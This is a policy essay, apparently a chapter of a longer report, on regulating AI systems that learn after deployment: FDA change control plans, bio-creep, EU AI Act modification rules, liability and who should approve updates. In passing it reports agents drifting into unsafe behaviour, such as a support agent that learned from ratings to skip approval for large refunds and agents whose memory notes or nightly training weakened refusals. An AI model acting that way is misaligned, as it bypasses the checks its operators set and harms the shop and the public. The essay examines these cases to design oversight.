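Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses a chest CT scan and reports whether it suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Lung specialists use the result with other evidence before resorting to an invasive test such as a biopsy. The FDA cleared the device with a change control plan in November 2025, 130 days after receiving the application on 30 June (FDA, 2025).

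The plan permits changes to three parts of the device. The examples in the last column are inferences from the plan's limits and the device's approved use.

| Part of the device | What may change | What would fall outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | A new architecture | A model that diagnoses a different disease |
| Training data | New data for retraining | Extending the device's use to children |
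| Inputs | Extra information besides the scan | Replacing the scan with other information |

The test is much the same for all three kinds of change. Imvaria has to compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original authorisation, and show at least that the new version is no worse.

The company has since used the plan to make a second version. It adds a newer type of neural network that takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the device falls back on version 1. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The authors include Imvaria's chief executive. (They write that the plan formed part of the device's first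 authorisation, in 2024, but FDA's summary shows that the 2025 application added it.)

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on only ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine, so there is only weak evidence that the update helped. It didn't help with early disease, since both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well.

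But the plan didn't require an improvement. Version 2 had to pass a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the new version could plausibly be worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If $\hat{d}$ is the measured change in the score, $\text{SE}$ is its standard error and $m$ is the margin, the new version passes when

$$\hat{d} - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -m$$

The margin for Fibresolve was 10 percentage points. The share of cases it found rose by 3.6 points with a standard error of about 2.6, which gives −0.7, well above −10. (The researchers used a resampling method instead of this formula, but it led to the same conclusion.)

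A non-inferiority test requires the company to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. In an ordinary test for a difference, a company can get a bad update through by testing so few cases that it finds no significant difference. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample makes the standard error large, so the update fails.

### How small losses can pass every test

A 10-point margin still allows real losses. With the same standard error, a version that missed four more of the 83 patients than its predecessor would pass. If three successive versions each did that, the device would go from finding 34 patients to 30, then 26, then 22. Its detection rate would fall from 41% to 27%, although every version had passed when compared with the one before.

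Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It also happened to the invented support agent when the company allowed it to lose half a point with each nightly update. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* reports simulations in which bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval policies that didn't control how often bad changes were approved. Policies that did control this kept bio-creep down and approved beneficial changes nearly as well.

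Fibresolve has some protection against this. Each version must also meet the original device's targets by showing that it finds more than 30% of cases and correctly rules out more than 80% of other patients. If Imvaria applies the first target to all 83 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version has to find at least 33 of them, only one fewer than version 1 found. This limit is much tighter than the 10-point margin.

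The version the company uses for comparison also matters. FDA's summary of the plan refers to the "prior version", while Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a comparison with the version that FDA originally authorised. These are the same for version 2 but not for version 3, and only comparison with a fixed version stops losses from building up. Section 515C requires a fixed comparison in a related situation. A company that seeks clearance for a device because it is equivalent to another device that has a plan must compare it with the version of that other device that existed before any changes under the plan.

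Using a fixed set of patients has drawbacks too. Each time Imvaria reuses the 300 patients, the test becomes less independent. The records date from 2005 to 2018, and 85.7% of the patients were White. If the device does badly on newer scanners or on groups with few patients in the data, every version could pass without anyone noticing the problem. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 26 of 168 public summaries reported race or ethnicity, so outsiders often can't check for such gaps.

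### Testing after approval

According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Vokinger and co-authors argued in 2021 that medical devices that learn need monitoring after approval and standardised tests while they learn. The Fibresolve study shows why monitoring matters, because it compares two versions on past patients and so can't measure how either performs on people having scans now.

US rules have moved partly in this direction. The law on change control plans came the following year, and modification protocols now cover monitoring in real use where applicable. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses plans for detecting changes in incoming data and responding to safety problems. Standardised tests are also now part of the system, but companies such as Imvaria run them between versions. Tests during learning would matter for an adaptive device, which may have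 no clear boundary between versions.

Monitoring can also be slow. Half of the patients in the Fibresolve study waited 213 days or more between their first assessment and their final diagnosis. If Imvaria checked a new version against the diagnoses of current patients, it would need at least seven months to gather the results. Under the rule that updates should be far enough apart to notice a fault and undo it, the device should change no more than about once or twice a year. That would matter little for a lung-scan reader, but it would be far too slow for a support agent whose shop changes its delivery areas every month.

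### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

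Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a recruitment tool starts phrasing its summaries differently but ranks applicants as before, the provider probably doesn't have to assess it again, even if the change was unplanned.

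Article 43(4) then makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires this description to be detailed and to explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

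The exception covers changes in performance as well as in the system, so describing a training method shouldn't be enough. A provider that wrote only "we will retrain the tool monthly on recent applications" would explain how the tool changes but not how its performance may change as a result. A better description would state how accurate the tool must stay, for which groups of applicants, and what happens if it falls short.

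Drift can't qualify for the exception, because nobody specified it in advance. It is a substantial modification only if it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose, and it is hard to tell when that has happened. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a provider that wants to stay within the law would do well to measure the total change since the assessment.

The EU AI Act gives companies more discretion than FDA does. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also approves its own plan for later changes. AI in a regulated product generally goes through that product's assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body. An independent assessor may therefore have examined a "pre-approved" change, or the company may only have written it down before the product went on sale.

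Article 15(4) deals with a different danger, feedback loops. If a system continues to learn, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must address any loops that remain. For example, an employer might interview only the applicants a recruitment tool recommends. If the tool wrongly ranks people who are changing careers near the bottom, the employer never meets them, the tool gets no evidence that it was wrong, and each round of training reinforces the mistake. Interviewing a few low-ranked applicants at random would help to break the loop.

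These high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Nobody has therefore had to rely on the exception for learning systems, and it is not yet clear how detailed a plan the authorities will expect.

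### Whether the support agent could have such a plan

A shop's support agent isn't a medical device, and answering questions about orders isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The company could still write a plan voluntarily. Pre-approval works well for Fibresolve because its purpose is narrow, its set of test cases is stable and its maker can foresee the changes. The invented support agent meets some of these conditions better than others.

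The support agent's purpose is narrow enough for the company to write down. The company can say that the agent answers questions about orders and issues refunds up to a certain amount, and that anything else would need a new review. But the agent also writes free text and pays out money itself, while Fibresolve only produces a yes-or-no result that a specialist then weighs. The agent's plan therefore has to limit what its tools can do as well as its purpose.

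The test set would be only partly stable. The rule that large refunds need approval should stay the same for years, and so should many answers about how to place an order. Other correct answers change whenever the shop changes its policies, so someone has to mark which answers to keep and which to revise. Customers, unlike lung scans, also adapt to get the result they want. Once a few customers discover that a certain story gets them a refund without approval, others may copy it, and a test set from last year won't contain that story.

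Whether the company can foresee the agent's changes depends on how it learns. If the supervisor adds notes about published policies, the company can predict the kind of change even though it doesn't know next year's returns period. If the agent writes its own notes on what pleased customers, or trains on their ratings, the company knows how the learning works but not what the agent will learn. A plan for this invented agent might look like this:

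| Change | What it must pass | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A note about a published policy | It matches the current policy, and the agent passes the approval test | The same evening |
| Monthly retraining on corrected conversations | The approval test, tests of all the answers it should keep, and some hidden cases | After a person has read the results |
| A lesson the agent draws from customers' ratings | Outside the plan | After a full review |
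| A higher refund limit, a new tool or a change to the approval rule | Outside the plan | After a full review |

Suppose the approval test is a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points below the reviewed version's score, and the company runs 1,000 cases on each version. The refunds lesson, which lowered the approval score from 99% to 98%, would pass narrowly. The shipping lesson, which lowered it to 95%, would fail, so the company would never have reached the version that skips approval on 12 of every 100 large refunds. With 300 cases, the refunds lesson would probably have failed too, so a company that wants its agent to learn quickly has a reason to pay for larger tests.

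The conditions are much harder for a general-purpose assistant to meet. If its purpose is to help with whatever the user asks, hardly any change falls outside that purpose, so the limit that most restricts changes to a medical device has almost no effect. No fixed set of cases can represent everything people will ask. Review time is also a problem, because FDA took 130 days to decide on one plan, and a developer that updates its model every five hours would release 624 versions in that time.

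A developer could instead approve the form of the changes in advance, for example by allowing only short, readable notes that can't alter the assistant's permissions. That would make changes easier to inspect and undo, but it wouldn't limit how they affect the assistant's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' agents behaved less safely even with notes from harmless tasks, so the developer would still have to test for this effect.

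## Who decides for general-purpose agents

No plan can list everything a general-purpose assistant might learn, so someone has to approve or reject changes as they arise. That could be the developer who trained the model, the organisation that deploys it, the person using it, or an outside reviewer such as a regulator. It could also be the agent itself, which already makes some of these decisions when it chooses which notes to keep or rewrites its own instructions.

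| Who decides | What they know | What they can stop | Who suffers if they get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and test results, but little about each customer's business | Changes to weights it hosts, but seldom a note in a customer's own store | Everyone who uses the model, and people they affect |
| Deploying organisation | Its own rules and complaints, but little about the model's insides | Notes, instructions, permissions and sometimes a move to a new version | Its customers, and its own finances |
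| User | What she wanted and whether she got it | Her own stored memories, if the product has settings for them | Herself, and anyone her agent deals with |
| Outside reviewer | What companies disclose and what its own tests find | Whatever the law allows, often only after release | The public, or users waiting for a delayed repair |
| Agent | Everything in the conversation, but little about what happens afterwards | Only what it would otherwise store or rewrite | Other people, since the agent loses nothing |

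The developer can find out whether an update weakened refusals in general, but it doesn't know that the hypothetical shop requires approval for large refunds. The shop can test that rule without learning what else the update changed.

A user has the best claim to decide what an agent learns if it affects nobody else. A customer who teaches a shop's support agent that large refunds need no approval has a much weaker claim, because she gains at the shop's expense.

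Letting the agent decide is fast and takes almost no resources, and no staff could read every note that thousands of agents write. But whatever misled the agent can also mislead it about what to keep. Shao's refund agent would probably have approved its own new habit, since the ratings were excellent.

An outside reviewer has no sales at stake, but it depends on access. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a government safety institute tests a fixed copy of a model. To audit a model that keeps learning, the institute would need continuing access to the training data, the updates and the current weights. Barez also doubts that such institutes would publish anything that would displease a developer.

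### When retraining makes a company the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its provider, usually the company that developed it. Providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

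A shop that retrains someone else's model will almost never become its provider. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical indicator is computing. If $C_0$ is the computing used to train the original model and $C_m$ is the computing used to modify it, the modifier counts as a provider when

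$$C_m > \frac{C_0}{3}$$

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate $C_0$ uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for any other model.

Training computing is usually proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so passing the limit means training on roughly a third as much data as the original developer used. If that developer used 15 trillion tokens, the shop, training every night on 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, would take about 13,700 years to reach 5 trillion. A business that trained on 5 billion tokens every five hours would get there in seven months, but only if the Commission counted all its rounds as one modification. Notes use no training computing, so they would not count towards the limit.

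The amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to how much an agent's behaviour has changed. The model that went wrong after training on insecure code had only one small round of fine-tuning. The European Commission calls training computing an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says its approach may change. Companies can, however, easily check whether they cross the threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold lets most businesses build on existing models with little burden. A business that crosses it has to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the business takes on the risk duties as well.

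It isn't always clear who modified a model. If the shop uploads conversations and the developer trains and hosts the adjusted copy, the developer may be the modifier, because the Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor. If the shop downloads an openly available model and trains it on its own computers, the shop is the modifier. When the original provider keeps training its own model, it is legally still the same model, however much it changes. If that model learned every night, the provider would have to keep the documentation current and continue assessing systemic risk.

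The awkward case is a shop that stays far below the threshold and trains away some of the model's refusals. The Commission reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee what a very large modification will do to systemic risk, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to ask if thousands of shops are training copies on conversations the provider never sees. (The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission will enforce the Act on this reading in the meantime.)

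### What sets off a new test

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detail on what the largest developers should do when a model changes. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers only models with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Anthropic is among the signatories, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

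A signatory must fully reassess the risks when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling them acceptable. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, such as through further training or access to new tools. If the signatory made the change deliberately and is releasing it, it must do the reassessment before the release. Otherwise it has a reasonable time after learning of the change. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

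This suits gradual learning fairly well because the developer compares the model with the case it made in its last report, so 40 small losses count together even if none is material alone. But the developer has to notice the losses. It is also unclear whether learning counts as a deliberate change, because the developer chose to switch on the training but didn't choose what the model learned. If it never counts, a model could lose much of its safety behaviour before anyone had to reassess it. A sensible reading would be that the developer must finish the reassessment before it releases the update that makes the total change material.

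Between full reassessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points. They choose these themselves, and have to describe and justify the choice in a safety framework. Samwald and colleagues suggest several kinds, and gradual learning would slip past most of them:

| Trigger point | Gradual training on use | Learning in notes alone |
|---|---|---|
| A set amount of further training computing | Sets it off eventually, perhaps after years | Never sets it off |
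| A new stage of development | Doesn't, if the model simply stays in use | Doesn't |
| New tools or more users | Only if those change as well | Switching memory on might, but later notes wouldn't |
| A set period of time | Does | Does |

Of the listed triggers, only a fixed schedule reliably catches both kinds of learning, and it is slow compared with Cursor's five-hour updates. A developer could instead use a drop in a behaviour score as the trigger, which would require running a small test continuously and keeping a larger one for when the score drops.

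Notes raise another difficulty because the chapter covers models, not the systems built around them. Signatories still have to consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Since Zhao and colleagues showed that notes from harmless tasks can make agents comply with harmful requests, a developer could hardly call that effect unforeseeable. The chapter also lists a model's capability to learn new tasks adaptively as a possible source of systemic risk. But if the shop keeps the notes on its own computers, the developer may never see their effects.

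The Code also affects who decides inside a developer. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how well others manage it, and giving the board assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this requirement as the one most in need of clarification. One accepted way to comply is to assign the monitoring to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products, so that someone who doesn't gain from releasing an update also examines it. However, the job description doesn't give this executive the power to refuse an update, so the monitoring doesn't amount to a review.

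### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, according to the National Law Review. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen lists the release date, supported languages and intended uses among the report's contents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the framework must cover how the developer uses outside assessors and how it will revisit the framework itself.

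None of this requires anyone's permission. The developer is also the first to judge whether a modification is substantial, because it has to publish before or at release. A single nightly update probably wouldn't qualify, even if 40 of them together would. Learning stored only in notes probably wouldn't count either, because it doesn't modify the model. The shop has no duties of this kind, because it never trained a frontier model.

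Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. A developer that updated its model every five hours would release about 1,750 versions between audits, so an auditor who tested only the latest version would learn little about the others. She could learn more by checking the update process. If the developer kept complete logs, she could pick 50 updates at random and see whether each had passed its tests, and whether anyone had ever rejected an update.

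The EU's AI Office can step in at other times. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and later that month it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the questions were about how developers monitor models already on the market. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, so a shop's agent and the model inside it could come under different regulators.

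The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, in which regulators could watch a model's behaviour in real time. This would solve the timing problem, but it would require regulators to have enough staff to act on what they saw and extensive access to users' conversations.

### What deployers and users can control

A deploying organisation's most direct control is version pinning, which means asking the developer for one named version of a model and staying on it until the organisation chooses to move. Barez gives "GPT-4-0613" as an example of a name that lets everyone know which model they are talking about. A model that learns continuously has no natural point at which a new version begins, so the developer would have to save and name copies at intervals.

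Pinning has limits even with an ordinary model. It keeps the weights the same, but the agent's notes, tools and instructions can still change. The pinned version also keeps its faults, and it is available only as long as the developer is willing to run it.

Notice of a change is useful if it gives the shop time to test the new version. If the shop needs two days to run 1,000 refund cases and read the failures, a notice on the morning of the change would help it trace later problems to the update, but would come too late to prevent them. If the developer updates every five hours, a notice for each update would be useless, and the shop would do better to ask for a warning whenever a measured behaviour changes by an agreed amount.

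Many customers may lack even basic rights of this kind. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), a summary of a conference for privacy and AI lawyers, warns that a supplier may substitute a new model or enable features that nobody considered in the original review. It says existing contracts may not give customers adequate notice of such changes or any real right to assess them. The article advises companies to reassess approved systems after material changes, and to keep the supplier's notices and records of their own decisions about them. It adds that a company investigating an incident may depend on a contractual right to the supplier's technical records.

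A right to refuse an update is useful to the shop only if the developer keeps the old version running or the shop can take its notes to another supplier. A large bank might negotiate for either. A shop with one agent will probably have to accept the standard terms, so its more dependable controls are the ones it holds itself, such as the refund limit in its payment system.

Some products give users memory settings. The useful ones let a person see, correct, or delete what the agent has stored, or turn storage off, though deleting something may not remove it from summaries or the model's weights. Businesses that use Anthropic's dreaming feature can hold rewritten notes for review. Even good settings require someone to look at what is stored, and a user who likes what her agent has learned has no obvious reason to check.

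### Liability for what a user taught

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, by the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), describes a harm that nobody intended. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. A human insurance agent uses the tool in his ordinary work, and over time it changes and begins to discriminate illegally against his clients.

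Wilf-Townsend considers all three for liability without settling on one. The insurance agent's work caused the change, but he didn't intend it and may have had no practical way to notice it. Suppose the tool now turns down 15% of applicants from one group and 10% from another. He would need about 680 clients from each group to detect the gap reliably, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for harmful answers. If he sees ten a week from each, that would take 68 weeks.

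The software company could send the same number of made-up applications to his copy of the tool overnight. It also chose to adapt a general model to an industry with its own risks and regulations. But the insurance agent changed the tool after buying it, and the company may have no access to his copy. If it has 2,000 customers with separate copies, it would have to check 2.7 million answers to test every copy once.

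Wilf-Townsend observes that AI companies are a natural target for regulation today because they have the expertise and also create the safeguards. When a model learns in use, however, people with far less expertise can also change it in lasting ways. The developer still designed how the model learns and could have limited what ordinary use could change, even if it seems harsh to blame the developer for a change it neither made nor saw.

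In an October 2026 column in Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal argues that organisations deploying a model should be strictly liable for any harm it causes, whatever precautions they took. This would apply once the developer had built guardrails that survive the forgetting that continual learning causes. He compares developers to electricity companies, whose liability ends at the household's meter. He gives the example of a law firm whose model becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes, which criminals could then exploit. The firm chose the training material, and a victim wouldn't have to prove that it had been careless.

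The comparison is imperfect because electricity doesn't change according to how a household uses it. A developer that sells a model along with its method of learning is more like an appliance maker, who can be responsible for a faulty design. The rule also doesn't settle Wilf-Townsend's case, because either the software company or the insurance agent's firm could be the deployer. The developer is protected only if its guardrails were durable enough, so many cases would depend on whether the guardrails were weak or the training was unusual. Barez expects that kind of question to become harder to answer. Strict liability would make a small firm more cautious, but it wouldn't give the firm a way to test its model, so the firm might just buy insurance or avoid such models.

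Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible if they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal, but those users may be hard to find or too poor to pay. Regulators could examine individual copies of a model as they change, which would reduce privacy, or restrict how developers let models learn, which would limit useful learning.

Courts could also ask who was able to test the changed copy and stop it. In the insurance example, that would usually be the software company if it hosts the tool, and the insurance agent's firm if it doesn't. But a company could then escape liability by making itself unable to inspect the copy, so the rule would work only alongside a duty to keep logs and retain some means of testing.

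### Dividing authority by reach and reversibility

Authority over a change could instead depend on its reach (how many people it could affect) and its reversibility (how fully someone could undo its effects, including anything the agent had already done because of it). This is a proposal, not a description of current practice.

| Reach | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| One person | The user decides | The user and the deployer both have to agree |
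| One organisation's customers | The deployer decides | The deployer decides after a second person has reviewed the change |
| Everyone who uses the model, or the wider public | The developer decides and gives notice | Someone independent of the product team can refuse, and an outside reviewer can check |

The agent may propose any change but has no authority of its own. Three changes to the invented support agent show how this would work.

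A customer asks a shop's agent to leave her parcels with a neighbour. The agent saves this preference in a note and shows it to her. She can delete it at any time. If the agent has misunderstood, one parcel goes to the wrong house, so she should decide, and the shop doesn't need to review the note. But a note that her refunds never need approval would grant a permission, even though it would look much the same in the memory store. The shop therefore has to decide which kinds of note a customer may control.

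**A new refund procedure.** The agent suggests letting customers who claim less than £20 get a refund by sending a photograph of the damage, without returning the item. Restoring the old procedure would take a minute but would not recover refunds already paid. With 200 claims a day averaging £15, the shop would pay out £3,000 a day. If half the claims were false and the shop took three days to notice, it would lose £4,500. It could reduce that loss to £225 by starting with 5% of customers. The shop should decide, since it pays for the refunds and neither the developer nor a regulator has much to add, but someone other than the supervisor who proposed the change should review it.

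**A weight update that affects refusals.** Nightly training has made the agent more willing to answer dangerous questions that have nothing to do with household goods. Rollback restores the weights but can't undo harm that an answer has already helped someone cause. If the update is to the developer's shared model, it belongs in the bottom right of the table. If it affects only the shop's own copy, the shop still shouldn't have sole say, because the people at risk may never have been its customers. Reach therefore has to include people the agent affects as well as people who use it. The developer should set a minimum standard for refusals that the shop can't lower. The developer couldn't enforce that standard if the weights were openly available, so any limits would have to come from the shop or the law.

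This scheme fails when people misjudge a change's reach in advance. Anyone sorting the harmless-looking notes in Zhao's experiments, for example, would have put them in the top row. Sorting changes one at a time also lets small changes add up to drift, so the shop would still have to measure the total change from the reviewed version, no matter who had approved each step.

The table also leaves out severity. A wrong note in a dosing assistant could kill a patient even if it affected no one else, while a silly greeting could reach millions of people and do no harm. Adding severity would fix this, but someone would have to estimate it for every change. A deployer in a hurry would be tempted to underestimate it, and an agent that rated its own notes would in effect be deciding which changes it may make.

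Another objection is that this scheme gives developers too much power. They would decide the changes that affect the most people, although they profit from releasing updates and know little about local circumstances. A minimum standard for refusals would also let one company decide what every customer's agent may discuss. Security testers would have reason to object, because their legitimate questions can look like an attacker's. Outside review is meant to limit developers' power, but the reviewers described above mostly act after release.

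Dividing authority can also leave nobody responsible. The developer may assume that the shop tests its own copy, while the shop assumes that the developer would have caught anything serious. The Mint column's rule avoids this by making one party responsible for everything. A small shop might do best to apply the same idea internally, by making one named person responsible for every change to the agent that the shop can refuse.
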